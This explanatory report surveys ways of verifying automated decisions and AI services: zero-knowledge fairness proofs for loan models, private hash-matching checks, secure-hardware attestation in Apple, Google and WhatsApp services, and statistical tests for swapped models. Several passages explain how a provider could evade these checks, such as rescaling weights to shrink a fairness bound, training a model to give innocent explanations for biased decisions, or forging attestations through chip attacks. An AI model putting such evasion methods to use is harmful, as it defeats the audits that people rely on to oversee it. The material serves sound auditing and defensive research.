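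in suitable units, and approves anyone who scores at least 1.5. The bank also subtracts 0.3 from the score of anyone with a certain sensitive attribute. An applicant without the attribute has an income of 2 and savings of 1. Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, moving a distance *r* away from her details can lower the score by at most *r*, so the gap between a score and the threshold is also a distance.

| Version of her application | Score | Decision | Distance to the threshold |
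|---|---|---|---|
| Without the attribute | 2.0 | Approve | 0.5 |
| With the attribute, bank subtracts 0.3 | 1.7 | Approve | 0.2 |
| With the attribute, bank subtracts 0.6 | 1.4 | Refuse | 0.1, on the wrong side |

If the bank subtracts 0.3, her radius is 0.2, the smaller of the first two distances. Someone with an income of 1.9 and savings of 0.9 is 0.14 away from her and gets the loan with or without the attribute. Someone with an income of 1.8 and savings of 0.8 is 0.28 away, outside the radius, and gets the loan only without the attribute. If the bank subtracts 0.6, the attribute alone would have changed her approval to a refusal, so her radius is 0.

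### Searching for the nearest boundary

To find the radius, the bank fixes the sensitive attribute at one value and computes how far the other entries can move before the decision changes. Researchers who study attacks on neural networks already had algorithms for this problem, which they call robustness. The bank runs one of these algorithms for each value of the attribute and takes the smallest distance. With several sensitive attributes, it runs the algorithm for every combination of values.

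The bank also has to check whether changing the attribute alone changes the decision. When 0.6 is subtracted, the two distances are 0.5 and 0.1, but the correct radius is 0 because that change alone flips the decision. The algorithm printed in the FairProof paper omits this check, so it would give this applicant a radius of 0.1, the smaller distance. Adding the check takes little computation, because the bank only has to prove what the model decides on her form for each value of the attribute.

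FairProof works on small neural networks whose neurons are ReLUs. A ReLU neuron passes on its weighted sum if the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as the same neurons stay on, the whole network behaves like a linear formula, much like the bank's score above. Each on/off pattern covers one region of possible applications, with flat faces, and the regions fit together without gaps. Their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so FairProof adapts an existing search algorithm, GeoCert, that visits only the nearby ones:

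1. Start in the region that contains the applicant, and list its faces by their distance from her.
2. Take the nearest face on the list.
3. If the decision changes at that face, stop and report the distance.
4. Otherwise cross into the neighbouring region, add its faces to the list, and return to step 2.

Computing the exact distance to a face requires an optimisation routine that would take a lot of computation to prove. FairProof instead uses the distance to the infinite plane containing the face, which it can compute with one short formula. The plane is never farther away than the face, so this shortcut can make the reported radius too small but not too large.

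### The five sub-proofs and the certificate

Proving the whole search directly would mean listing every region of the network for every customer. Instead, the bank proves five things about the regions it actually visited:

1. **Starting region.** The committed weights, applied to the applicant's form, give the on/off pattern and the region that the bank claims.
2. **Distances.** The bank computed the distance to each face correctly.
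3. **Neighbours.** Each region the search entered belongs to the committed model and shares the crossed face with the region before it. Neighbouring regions differ in exactly one neuron, which makes this easy to check.
4. **Boundary.** The search stopped at a face where the network's scores for "approve" and "refuse" are equal, and didn't pass one earlier.
5. **Order.** At every step, the bank took the nearest face on the list. Otherwise it could skip a boundary close to the applicant and report one farther off.

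The bank then proves that the reported radius is the smallest result across the attribute values, and that the committed model made the decision. The customer receives the decision, the radius and the proof. She can check them on her phone without an auditor or anyone else's data.

Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on three standard datasets: Adult (predicting income), Default Credit and German Credit. The sensitive attribute was gender in the first two and foreign-worker status in the third. The networks had two hidden layers with two to eight neurons each. Proving a certificate on a desktop processor took 1.17 to 4.90 minutes, averaged over 100 test cases, plus 0.7 to 3.6 minutes of work that the bank could do beforehand. For the German data, the proof was 43.5 KB. According to UCSD ML, the blog of a machine-learning group at the University of California, San Diego, checking took at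 most about three seconds and the proof size was 200 KB.

The prototype doesn't implement the commitment to the weights, which Yadav and colleagues treat as a solved problem. Model uniformity depends on this commitment, and the timings don't include it.

A proof reveals how many faces the search crossed for each attribute value, and the customer also knows the network's architecture. The radius also shows roughly how far she is from a different decision. Someone who collected many certificates could use them to map the boundary of the bank's secret model.

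### What a good certificate can hide

The radius depends on how close the applicant is to the threshold as well as on what the sensitive attribute does, so a large radius isn't evidence that the bank ignores the attribute. An applicant who scores 3.0 at the bank that subtracts 0.3 has distances of 1.5 and 1.2, so she gets a certificate of 1.2. At a second bank, which uses the same formula but ignores the attribute, someone who scores 1.52 gets a certificate of 0.02. The bank that discriminates has issued the larger certificate. A bank that refused everybody would have no boundary, so its certificates would be unlimited.

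The experiments don't separate these two effects. Yadav and colleagues varied the weight decay, a training setting that discourages large weights, to get fairer and less fair models, because earlier work had found that models which fit their training data too closely tend to be less fair. The models with weight decay got larger radii. But weight decay also tends to make a network's decisions change less abruptly, which could enlarge the radii even if no attribute were sensitive.

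The radius also depends on the bank's choice of units. If the bank records savings in units half as large, the applicant's savings become 2 and the weight on savings becomes 0.4. Every decision stays the same, but her radius rises from 0.20 to 0.28. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a domain expert supply the distance measure, and in their experiments they put all entries on a common statistical scale. The proof does not show that the chosen scale reflects which applicants are actually alike. The bank could also still rely on entries that stand in for the attribute, such as a postcode, as it could with the reversed-gender test.

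Luck and colleagues note that FairProof avoids the problems of schemes that rely on a reference dataset, because it uses no test data that a bank could tailor. However, it gives no assurance before the bank starts using the model, so a regulator who wants to approve a model in advance would need another method.

Franzese and colleagues object that FairProof makes customers wait minutes for a decision from a network of about 130 parameters and doesn't seem to scale. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that FairProof may be infeasible for very large models and suggest proving fairness only for the final layers. The certificate would then cover people for whom the earlier layers produce similar outputs, and these might not be the people with similar applications.

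### OATH: receipts for customers, proofs for an auditor

OATH, the scheme by Franzese and colleagues, checks group fairness and so needs the decisions of many customers. Instead of giving each customer a proof, it has each of them leave a commitment to her own application and decision, which an auditor uses later. It has three phases:

1. **Certification.** The bank commits to its model and to a set of calibration records. It sets a separate approval threshold for each group, and proves to the auditor that approval rates on those records differ by no more than a public limit.
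2. **Answering customers.** The customer and the bank exchange signed copies of the application and the decision. The customer's device hashes both, together with some random bits, and sends the hash to the auditor.
3. **Audit.** The bank proves that the gap in approval rates over all the recorded decisions is within the limit. The auditor then draws random records from each group. For each one, the bank proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's hash.

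If a record fails the check, the customer or the bank can settle the dispute by revealing the signed copy, which shows who changed the record.

To reduce its measured gap by *ε*, a bank must falsify records or use another model for at least a fraction *ε*/2 of the customers in one group. If the auditor randomly draws *ν* records from each group, the bank escapes detection with probability at most (1 − *ε*/2)^*ν*. Franzese and colleagues use 3,800 records from each group. With that sample, a bank with a true gap of six percentage points and a limit of five must hide one point, and its chance of escaping detection is at most about five in a billion. If it needs to hide only a quarter of a point, the chance is at most about 0.9%.

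The customer's part takes about 0.23 seconds whatever the size of the model, because it involves no zero-knowledge proof. The audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop for logistic regression, a simple scoring formula. For an image network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds of offline work per query, averaged over a million queries, or about 112 days of computing in total. Proving every decision individually would take about 17 years.

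### How much OATH needs its auditor

With OATH, a bank's customer can confirm only that the bank signed her decision. To check whether the committed model made it, she relies on the auditor to collect the hashes, draw the sample at random, and report the result honestly. At a large bank, the sample probably won't include her case.

She can't check the auditor's work afterwards either. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2026), an MIT student project that extends OATH, explains the authentication codes behind its proofs. The bank can't forge a code without the auditor's secret key. Because the auditor could forge one, a transcript of the audit convinces nobody else.

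Franzese and colleagues assume that the bank, the auditor and the customers don't collude, and argue that severe legal penalties make this assumption reasonable. They also assume that other safeguards keep out invented customers, since a bank could otherwise improve its statistics by approving imaginary applicants from the disadvantaged group. The auditor also has no independent record of what the bank told real customers who never send their hashes.

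In the first phase, the bank normally picks the calibration records, so it could choose ones on which a biased model looks fair. Franzese and colleagues argue that the third phase would reveal this because it measures the gap on real customers. They considered having the auditor supply the records instead, but gathering them would be expensive and a dishonest auditor could rig them too. Their argument is convincing for approval rates. It is less so for the measures OATH also supports that compare only people who would have repaid, or only people who wouldn't, because a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

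### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Equal approval rates can hide unfair treatment. Rathi and colleagues use an example from the fairness literature in which a lender approves the same share of two groups, but chooses the most creditworthy members of one and the least creditworthy members of the other. The lender passes a test of approval rates although it has treated similar people very differently. It could later justify discriminating against the second group by citing that group's defaults.

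The way OATH achieves equal rates can break individual fairness. Suppose the bank requires a score of 1.5 from one group and 1.3 from the other. An applicant who scores 1.4 gets a loan only if she belongs to the second group, so FairProof should give her a radius of 0. The same bank can honestly pass under OATH and fail under FairProof, and a proof cannot determine which result should count.

Rathi and colleagues added two tests of individual fairness to OATH. One applies the reversed-gender test, or its equivalent for another sensitive attribute, to every real application. The other compares every pair of real customers and requires equal decisions whenever their other details are close enough. The second test is slow because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of customers. It is also too strict for most lenders, since any bank with a threshold and enough customers will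 have two very similar people on opposite sides of it. The auditor learns only whether the bank passed, not how many pairs broke the rule or which customers were in them.

### Earlier schemes and their data

OATH was partly a response to Confidential-PROFITT, a 2023 scheme by Shamsabadi and colleagues for decision trees and random forests. It lets a company prove that it trained its model with a particular fairness-aware algorithm, without revealing the model or the training data. But Franzese and colleagues point out that the company can run that algorithm on forged data on which the trained model looks fair. A customer would also need proof that the certified model made the decision about her.

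The proof in *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* is a single message that any number of people can check at different times, so no particular auditor has to take part in the proof. It takes longer to produce than earlier proofs but requires less communication. Customers still have to accept the fairness constraint that somebody chose.

In *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2020), a regulator holds a set of test samples, queries a company's secret model through a cryptographic protocol, and signs a certificate if the model passes. The design protects against a company that breaks the protocol but assumes that the regulator follows it. The company may also know the test samples in advance.

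Fairness as a Service (FaaS), a system by Toreini, Mehrnezhad and van Moorsel (2023), lets anyone, including activists and experts, recompute a model's fairness statistic without seeing the individual cases. For each case, the company publishes an encrypted entry covering the person's group, the true outcome and the model's prediction, with a proof that the entry is well formed. But a well-formed entry can still contain false data, and the company would need a further proof to show that the prediction came from the model it really uses.

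### FairZK: a score computed from the weights

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, avoid running the model on test cases altogether. They calculate an upper limit on the gap between two groups from the model's weights and two kinds of summary statistics. For each entry on the form, such as income, one statistic is the difference *δ* between the two groups' averages. The other is the spread *Δ*, the farthest that anyone's value lies from the average of their own group. For logistic regression with weights *w*, the limit is

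> gap ≤ ¼ × |sum of *w* × *δ*| + ½ × (sum of |*w*| × *Δ*),

where both sums run over the entries. The factors come from the steepest slope of the curve that turns a weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1, which is ¼.

Suppose the weights are again 0.6 and 0.8, the groups' average incomes differ by 0.5 and their average savings by 0.25, and income and savings each have a spread of 2. The first term is ¼ × (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.125, and the second is ½ × (1.2 + 1.6) = 1.4. The limit is therefore 1.525, although no gap can be larger than 1. Nearly all of it comes from the spread, which does not measure differences between the groups.

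For neural networks the calculation goes layer by layer, using the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a list of numbers. The errors multiply, and the limits become enormous. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on the Adult data with increasing efforts to make them fair:

| Network | Measured gap in approval rates | FairZK's limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.138 | 98.37 |
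| Second | 0.095 | 56.99 |
| Third | 0.007 | 54.79 |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits exceed 1, and say that finding tight ones is an open problem. They propose using the limit as a relative score, either adjusted for the size of the network or compared with scores for public models. In their tests, fairer models got lower scores, but not in proportion. From the second network to the third, the measured gap fell by more than 90%, but the score fell by only 4%. The training methods that made the models fairer were also inspired by the terms in the formula, so they might lower the score more reliably than other methods.

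A bank could also lower the formula's limit without changing any decision, because the limit is on the difference between the groups' average scores before the bank applies any cut-off. Suppose a logistic regression model approves everyone who scores at least 0.5. If the bank divides all the weights by 100, each applicant's score moves closer to 0.5 but stays on the same side. No decision changes, but the limit in the example falls from 1.525 to about 0.015.

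The system proved the score of a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on one core of a laptop processor. The proof is 1,175 MB and takes 15.8 seconds to check, but the bank needs only one per model, and Zhang and colleagues expect other commitment schemes to make the proof smaller. Most of the work goes into proving each layer's stretching factor. The bank supplies a full set of candidate values, and the proof includes a check that they belong to independent directions, so the bank can't leave out the largest.

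FairZK's speed advantage over OATH comes partly from newer proof methods. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the core of OATH with their own tools, proving 7,600 decisions of a small network took 5.8 seconds, compared with 0.47 seconds for proving FairZK's score. They left out other parts of OATH's audit, so a full audit would take longer.

FairZK doesn't need an auditor to draw cases, but someone has to supply the statistics. Zhang and colleagues suggest using census figures, or a private dataset whose owner proves that the statistics were calculated correctly. Census figures may not match the people who apply to a particular bank, and the limit doesn't cover applicants outside the stated spread. An applicant would need a separate proof that the scored model made her decision.

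### Proving that an explanation is honest

A bank may prefer to give a refused applicant a reason that she can't contest. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets the bank prove that it computed an explanation by a fixed procedure from the same model that made the decision.

The procedure is a version of LIME, a common way to explain a single decision. It generates several hundred variations on the applicant's form, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The explanation consists of the entries with the largest weights in that formula. For example, it might show that low savings counted most against her. A dishonest bank could run LIME on a different model, or keep changing the settings and the random variations until it got a harmless explanation.

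ExpProof removes these options. The bank commits to the weights and a secret random number in advance, and the settings are either public or part of the commitment. The customer then sends her own random number. A hash function turns the sum of the two numbers into the variations, so neither side controls them. The bank proves the model's answer for every variation. It also proves that its linear formula is close to the best possible fit, and it does this without repeating the calculation that found the formula.

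In tests with 300 variations and networks with two layers of 16 neurons, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to make a proof. The customer needed 0.12 seconds to check it, and the proof was about 13 KB. If an applicant is far from the threshold, all the variations may get the same decision, which leaves the explanation empty. For these cases, Yadav and colleagues built a version that first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes. Making a proof with this version took nearly five minutes.

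The bank can still cheat when it trains the model. Earlier research showed that a model can learn to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations, usually because its maker adds a term for this to the training objective. The explanation would then be misleading even though the proof that the bank followed the procedure was valid. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this requires a proof of training, which would have to show that the objective contained no such term. They say a trustworthy explanation needs both ExpProof and an explanation method that is faithful and stable. The customer would also have to accept LIME itself, which fits a linear formula around her application and can only approximate what the model does there.

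### Secret lists used to scan messages

Some automated decisions depend on a secret list. Services find known images of child sexual abuse by comparing each picture's perceptual hash, a short fingerprint designed to survive small edits, with a list of hashes of known images. The list has to stay secret so that offenders can't test their pictures against it. In 2021 Apple proposed a system that would compare users' photos with such a list without revealing the list to users or non-matching photos to Apple. Critics feared that a government could add political images to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

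Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three checks for systems of this kind:

- Outside groups can certify that they approved the list the service is using, and users can verify this.
- The service can prove that a particular lawful image isn't on the list, without revealing what is.
- Users eventually learn if the system wrongly flagged their content.

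The second check is the closest to a zero-knowledge proof about a loan, but it keeps the list secret instead of the model's weights. A newspaper could ask for a proof that a well-known protest photograph isn't on the list. But people can ask only about images they think of, and a proof about one photograph doesn't cover another taken a few metres away.

The first check covers the whole list, but users have to trust the groups that approve it. A government with power over all of these groups could get an image added, and every certificate would still be valid. Requiring approval from groups in several countries would make this harder. The third check doesn't depend on anyone's approval of the list, but users get the notice only after the service has flagged the content, and someone may already have looked at it. Scheffler and colleagues accept that cryptography can't fully resolve the doubts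 about the list or the software that uses it.

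## Deployed services that users' devices check through secure hardware

Apple, Google and Meta run AI services in which the user's phone checks a server before sending it any data. The checks use attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, and a public log where anyone can look up that software. They don't use zero-knowledge proofs. Attestation adds so little computation that a service can offer it for every request, but users have to trust the chip's maker and whoever inspected the software.

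### How attestation works

Most of these services use server chips with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The chip encrypts the memory there and keeps the server's own operating system and administrators out. Apple's own servers work differently, because Apple locks down the whole machine. In both cases the procedure is roughly this:

1. Measure. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the first software it loads. That software checks the hash of the next layer before starting it, and so on up to the program that runs the model. The resulting hashes are called the measurement.
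2. Make keys. The server generates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for it, and a private key, which decrypts that data and never leaves the protected hardware.
3. Sign. The chip signs the measurement together with the public key. Its signing key is unique to that chip, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the chip is genuine.
4. Compare. The user's phone verifies the certificate and the signature, then confirms that the measurement matches an entry in the public log.
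5. Send. The phone encrypts the request with the server's public key. If any check has failed, it sends nothing.

The chip has to sign the public key as well as the measurement. Otherwise a provider could send the phone a genuine attestation from a server running the expected software, then supply the key of a different server that copies everything it receives.

The statement also has to be fresh. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an early version of WhatsApp's service did not ensure this. Someone who broke into one server once could have reused its attestation indefinitely, on a fake server anywhere in the world. Users' phones now send a random number with each connection, and the chip's signature has to cover that number.

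An attestation verifies only which software is on the machine, whereas a zero-knowledge proof verifies the computation itself, whatever machine the provider used. With an attestation, the user infers that the answer is the software's real output because the chip is supposed to prevent interference. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that software with a flaw or backdoor still passes the check, because its measurement matches the expected value.

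### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI features that need larger models than a phone can run. The server has to decrypt a request to answer it, so Apple needed a way to show that nobody could read the data there. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts each request only for a small set of servers whose measurements match a release in the log. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and they run only code that Apple has signed. Apple promises to publish the software image for every release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update comes out first. Outside researchers can run a slightly modified copy of the software on a Mac with tools that Apple released in October 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties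 for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

Apple also tried to prevent attacks on a chosen individual. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and each request carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user. An attacker who took over one server therefore couldn't steer a particular person's requests to it. This also helps with model uniformity, because a provider can't easily give one person a different model if it doesn't know which requests are theirs. But *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that the relay companies, Fastly and Cloudflare, could identify a user if they colluded with Apple. A bank couldn't copy this part of the design, because it has to know who is applying for a loan.

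Apple both makes the chips in its own servers and runs the service, so the certificate in step 3 comes from the company that the user is trying to check. A dishonest Apple could certify a server without the promised protections. As a safeguard, staff take high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, several teams cross-check the servers when they reach the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. For this part of the guarantee, users rely on Ernst & Young, which examined Apple's account of its controls over setting up the servers for the year to April 2026, given in Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026).

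In June 2026, Apple began to extend the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions. The attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised depends on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so no manufacturer could forge it alone. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

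### Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil

Google's Private AI Compute began with a weaker check. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a version in which the phone verifies only a front-end server. That server passes the request to other servers, including those that run Gemini, and Google's internal systems check these against values that Google holds. Google published hashes of the server programs but left outside inspection of the attestations to a later release. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the service and noted that its review had limited coverage of several parts, including the attestation between the front end and the model servers.

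In September 2026, Google published the results of another independent audit and a tamper-proof public record of the server software for Private AI Compute. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that phones will be able to verify that the software is authentic and unaltered before sending data. Google also plans to let the service remember earlier sessions, which it previously erased, and to encrypt that memory with keys held only on users' devices.

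WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises messages and suggests replies. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the phone requires a signed log entry for the code, the models and the system prompts (the hidden instructions placed before a user's request). Meta gives the code to eligible researchers but keeps the models and prompts private. A user can therefore confirm that her request was processed with a prompt that Meta had logged, but she can't read the prompt.

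WhatsApp users can also export a report that lists the data they sent, the response and the attestation. Web searches are the one deliberate exception to the service's privacy. When the model starts a search, it sends a query of up to 100 characters out of the protected area in readable form, first to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search company. Users can see the query and can turn searching off.

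Tinfoil (2026) runs open models for its customers and extends attestation to their weights. An ordinary attestation measures a server as it starts, but the weights, which can be hundreds of gigabytes, load from disk afterwards. Tinfoil computes a Merkle root of the weight files and puts it in the start-up settings that the chip measures. The operating system then checks every block it reads from the disk against that root and returns an error if a block doesn't match.

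If a model's weights are public, customers can check on each request that the provider is using them. Anyone can download the weights, recompute the root hash and compare it with the one in the attestation. A mismatch would expose a provider that quietly served a compressed version. If the weights are secret, customers can confirm only that the root hash is the same from one request to the next.

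Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a design in which a key server, rather than the user, checks the attestation and decides whether to release the decryption keys. This is research, not a deployed service. Anthropic was also exploring versions in which other organisations would run their own key servers.

### Why everyone has to see the same log

Suppose a provider has two versions of its software, and one secretly copies users' data. Both run on genuine chips, so both have valid attestations. If phones got the list of approved measurements directly from the provider, the provider could send one user a list that includes the bad version and send everyone else the proper list. Every phone's check would pass, just as every customer's check passes when a bank gives each of them a commitment to a different model.

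WhatsApp's service had a related flaw before its launch. The phone encrypted its request with a public key from the server so that the relay couldn't read it, but a malicious server could have given each user a different key and used the keys to recognise people. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* contrasts this with Apple's design, which publishes such keys in the log. Phones using WhatsApp's service now get the key from an outside company.

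A log built as a Merkle tree makes this kind of cheating hard to hide. Its root is a hash that depends on every entry, and the operator signs each new root. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday, with root *R*, and has eight today. The operator sends the phone *S*, the combined hash of the four new entries. The phone hashes *R* and *S* together and checks that the result matches today's root. If the operator had changed or removed one of the first four entries, the two would not match. This check is called a consistency proof, and it takes only a few dozen hashes even for a log with millions of entries.

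The operator could still keep two logs and show one of them only to the victim. Entries would only ever be added to each log, so consistency proofs alone wouldn't reveal the second one. But the two logs have different roots, so if the victim's phone compares its signed root with anyone else's for the same number of entries, the conflicting roots prove that the operator cheated. The operator can't merge the logs later, because no new root would be consistent with both old ones, so it has to keep the victim from ever seeing a root from the log everyone else sees.

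An applicant who fears that the bank singled her out can compare the log she was shown with what other people saw. A random sample of decisions would probably miss her case, but she needs only one comparison with someone who saw the real log.

However, people who see the same log don't necessarily get the same software. Entries in WhatsApp's log stay valid for weeks or months, depending on the component, and old and new versions run side by side during an update. A bank could openly log two models and use the harsher one for certain postcodes. To guarantee that the bank uses the same model for everyone, customers' phones would have to accept only one current entry for each kind of decision.

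### Certificate Transparency

Public logs already protect ordinary web browsing. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, which it gets from one of many issuing organisations. A dishonest or hacked issuer could make a false certificate for a bank's website and show it to only a few victims without the bank knowing. Under Certificate Transparency, issuers submit certificates to public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, and browsers check for these promises. The bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it didn't request.

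For Apple to accept a log, its operator has to add each certificate within 24 hours of promising to and keep the log available at least 99% of the time, but users don't have to do anything.

Sachde (2024) explains that even here, browsers don't check that every certificate they receive is in the log. They rely on log operators' promises to add certificates, and they require promises from two operators so that one dishonest operator can't get an unlogged certificate accepted.

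Phones running WhatsApp depend on one operator, Cloudflare, to keep the log intact. Meta acknowledges that the log is a simple list that Cloudflare maintains and signs, not a Merkle tree, so a phone can't verify for itself that nobody has removed an entry. Cloudflare numbers its signatures in sequence, and the reports users export include the number. If two reports had the same number but different hashes for the same component, that would be evidence of a false entry.

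A log of software is also harder to monitor than a log of certificates. A bank can easily recognise a certificate it never requested, but a new entry in Apple's log is the hash of a large software package, and somebody has to get the package and search it for code that leaks data. Because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software, phones may send data to a release for months before outsiders can examine it. Until then, the log preserves evidence of wrongdoing but doesn't prevent it.

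Researchers also have to work mainly from compiled programs because Apple publishes source code for only some of the critical parts. NCC Group (2025) reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries and concluded that full verifiability would require every file and program to be open source and covered by attestation.

### Flaws in the software around the chip

Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's service before launch, eight of them serious. In two cases, an attacker could have changed what a server did without changing its measurement, because the server loaded settings and hardware descriptions that the chip hadn't measured. In another, phones accepted the version number that the chip's firmware reported for itself, so they could have accepted an outdated server with known weaknesses as a current one.

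Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly before the launch, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to implementation mistakes rather than fundamental defects in secure hardware, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

Apple's service has also had a serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) announced that Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, had received a $150,000 reward for finding it. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) reported that a faulty start-up check let him write files to a server with the highest privileges and divert data linked to users' AI requests to his own machine. Attestation does not protect against mistakes in the official software, but Apple had invited outside research, which gave someone a reason to look for this one.

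### Attacks on the chips

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on secure server hardware, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The first two affect only machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail affects the latest protections from Intel and AMD, and also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker with physical access to a server could use TEE.fail to extract secret keys. With a chip's attestation key, the attacker could sign false statements about what software a server was running, and users' phones would accept them.

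The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix because its technology isn't meant to withstand physical attacks, and Intel also said its products don't cover such attacks. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a business that rents servers and trusts the cloud company not to tamper with them. It leaves a much bigger gap when users want to check the provider itself, because the provider often owns the servers.

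An attacker may not need physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software-only attack on AMD's technology. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time and that a dishonest server operator could use it to read and change the protected memory and forge attestations. WhatsApp and Google both use this AMD technology. On users' phones, WhatsApp refuses servers whose firmware is too old, which protects users after a manufacturer has fixed a flaw and Meta has raised the minimum version.

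A stolen key could also let an outsider pose as the service. To prevent this, Meta logs the identities of the chips it uses, and Apple does the same in its ledger for its machines at Google, so a key from any other computer fails the check. Neither list stops a provider from extracting keys from its own listed chips. Apple's requirement for two independent vendors offers more protection, since an attacker would have to defeat both kinds of hardware. Meta does not try to defend against collusion with its chip suppliers, and NCC Group cautions that the AMD and NVIDIA technologies have "imperfect track records".

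### Cost and trust compared with proofs

Tinfoil found that its check on weights made loading a model from disk take about 80% longer in the worst case. Loading usually happens only once, when the server starts, and the model then runs at full speed. The hashes added about 0.8% to the storage, and the one-time preparation of a 554-gigabyte model took 13 and a half minutes.

| | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
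|---|---|---|
| Extra computing per answer | Little | Roughly 50 to 100 times the answer itself |
| When the check happens | Before the user sends data | Usually minutes after the answer |
| Version of the model | The ordinary one | Usually an integer version |
| What the user relies on | The chip maker, the firmware and people who inspect the logged software | Cryptographic assumptions and a correct verifier |
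| If the provider tampers with its own server | It may be able to forge the attestation | It still can't prove a false statement |
| Keeping data from the provider | Yes, if the hardware and software are sound | No, the provider sees the input |

Someone who extracts a chip's key can forge attestations for any software until the manufacturer or the service revokes the chip. A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the provider's hardware, so a stolen key wouldn't help anyone forge one. But proofs don't hide a user's question from the provider, and privacy is the main reason Apple, Google and Meta built these services.

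### What users can and cannot check

If the chip and the logged software are sound, a WhatsApp user can confirm which code handled her messages and that Meta couldn't read them while they were in the protected area. She can't check whether the summary omitted or misreported a message. A Tinfoil customer can confirm that the model has the published weights, but not that its answers are true. None of these services lets users check whether the model treats similar people alike.

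The evidence is also hard to use in a dispute. The signatures in WhatsApp's exported report cover the software and the connection key but not the response. Someone could edit the response in the file and every signature would still be valid, so the report can't prove to a court what the model answered. A zero-knowledge proof covers the output, so it would fail verification if someone edited the response.

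Secure hardware could also support fairness checks. A bank could run its scoring model in a protected area, next to a small program that runs the reversed-gender test on each application. The software could sign the application, the decision, the Merkle root of the weights and the test result, using a key that the chip's attestation covers. The applicant's phone would then verify a few signatures and look up the software and the weights in a public log. This would work for a large model and take about twice the computation of a single decision, because the model would run twice.

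The applicant would get the same narrow guarantee as from a zero-knowledge proof of that test, but she would also have to trust that the bank hadn't extracted the signing key from a server in its own building.

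## Tests that users run on a service without its cooperation

Proofs and attestation are available only if the provider builds them into its service. Users can test a service that offers neither by sending it ordinary requests and comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model.

Comparing one answer from each source is rarely enough, because a language model picks its words partly at random and two runs of the same model usually differ. Users therefore collect many answers from each source and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

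### The two-sample test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard problem in statistics. Let *P* be the distribution of the reference copy's answers to a fixed set of prompts, and *Q* the distribution of the service's answers. The null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q*. The user draws the same number of answers from each and computes their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance. In the version that worked best, two answers to the same prompt score one point for every position where they have the same token. Then

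> MMD = average score within the reference set + average score within the service's set − 2 × average score between the sets.

If the service runs the reference model, answers from different sets match about as often as answers from the same set, and the result is close to zero.

Suppose the prompt is a request for three colours. The reference copy returns "red blue green" and "red blue grey", and the service returns "blue red green" and "blue red pink". Within each set, the two answers match in two positions. Of the four pairs with one answer from each set, only one pair matches, in one position, so the average is 0.25. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5.

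To judge whether 3.5 is large, the user can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate. The other two ways of splitting these four answers give −1 and −2.5, so the true split gives the highest value. But with only three possible splits, that would happen by chance one time in three. With hundreds of answers, the user can reshuffle them a thousand times and reject the null hypothesis only if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as high as the true one. An honest service then fails at most about one test in twenty.

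Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt. In simulations, they compared original models with compressed or watermarked copies. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. Complete changes of model were easier to detect, and the test detected all of them outside the Llama family and about three in four of the hardest ones within it.

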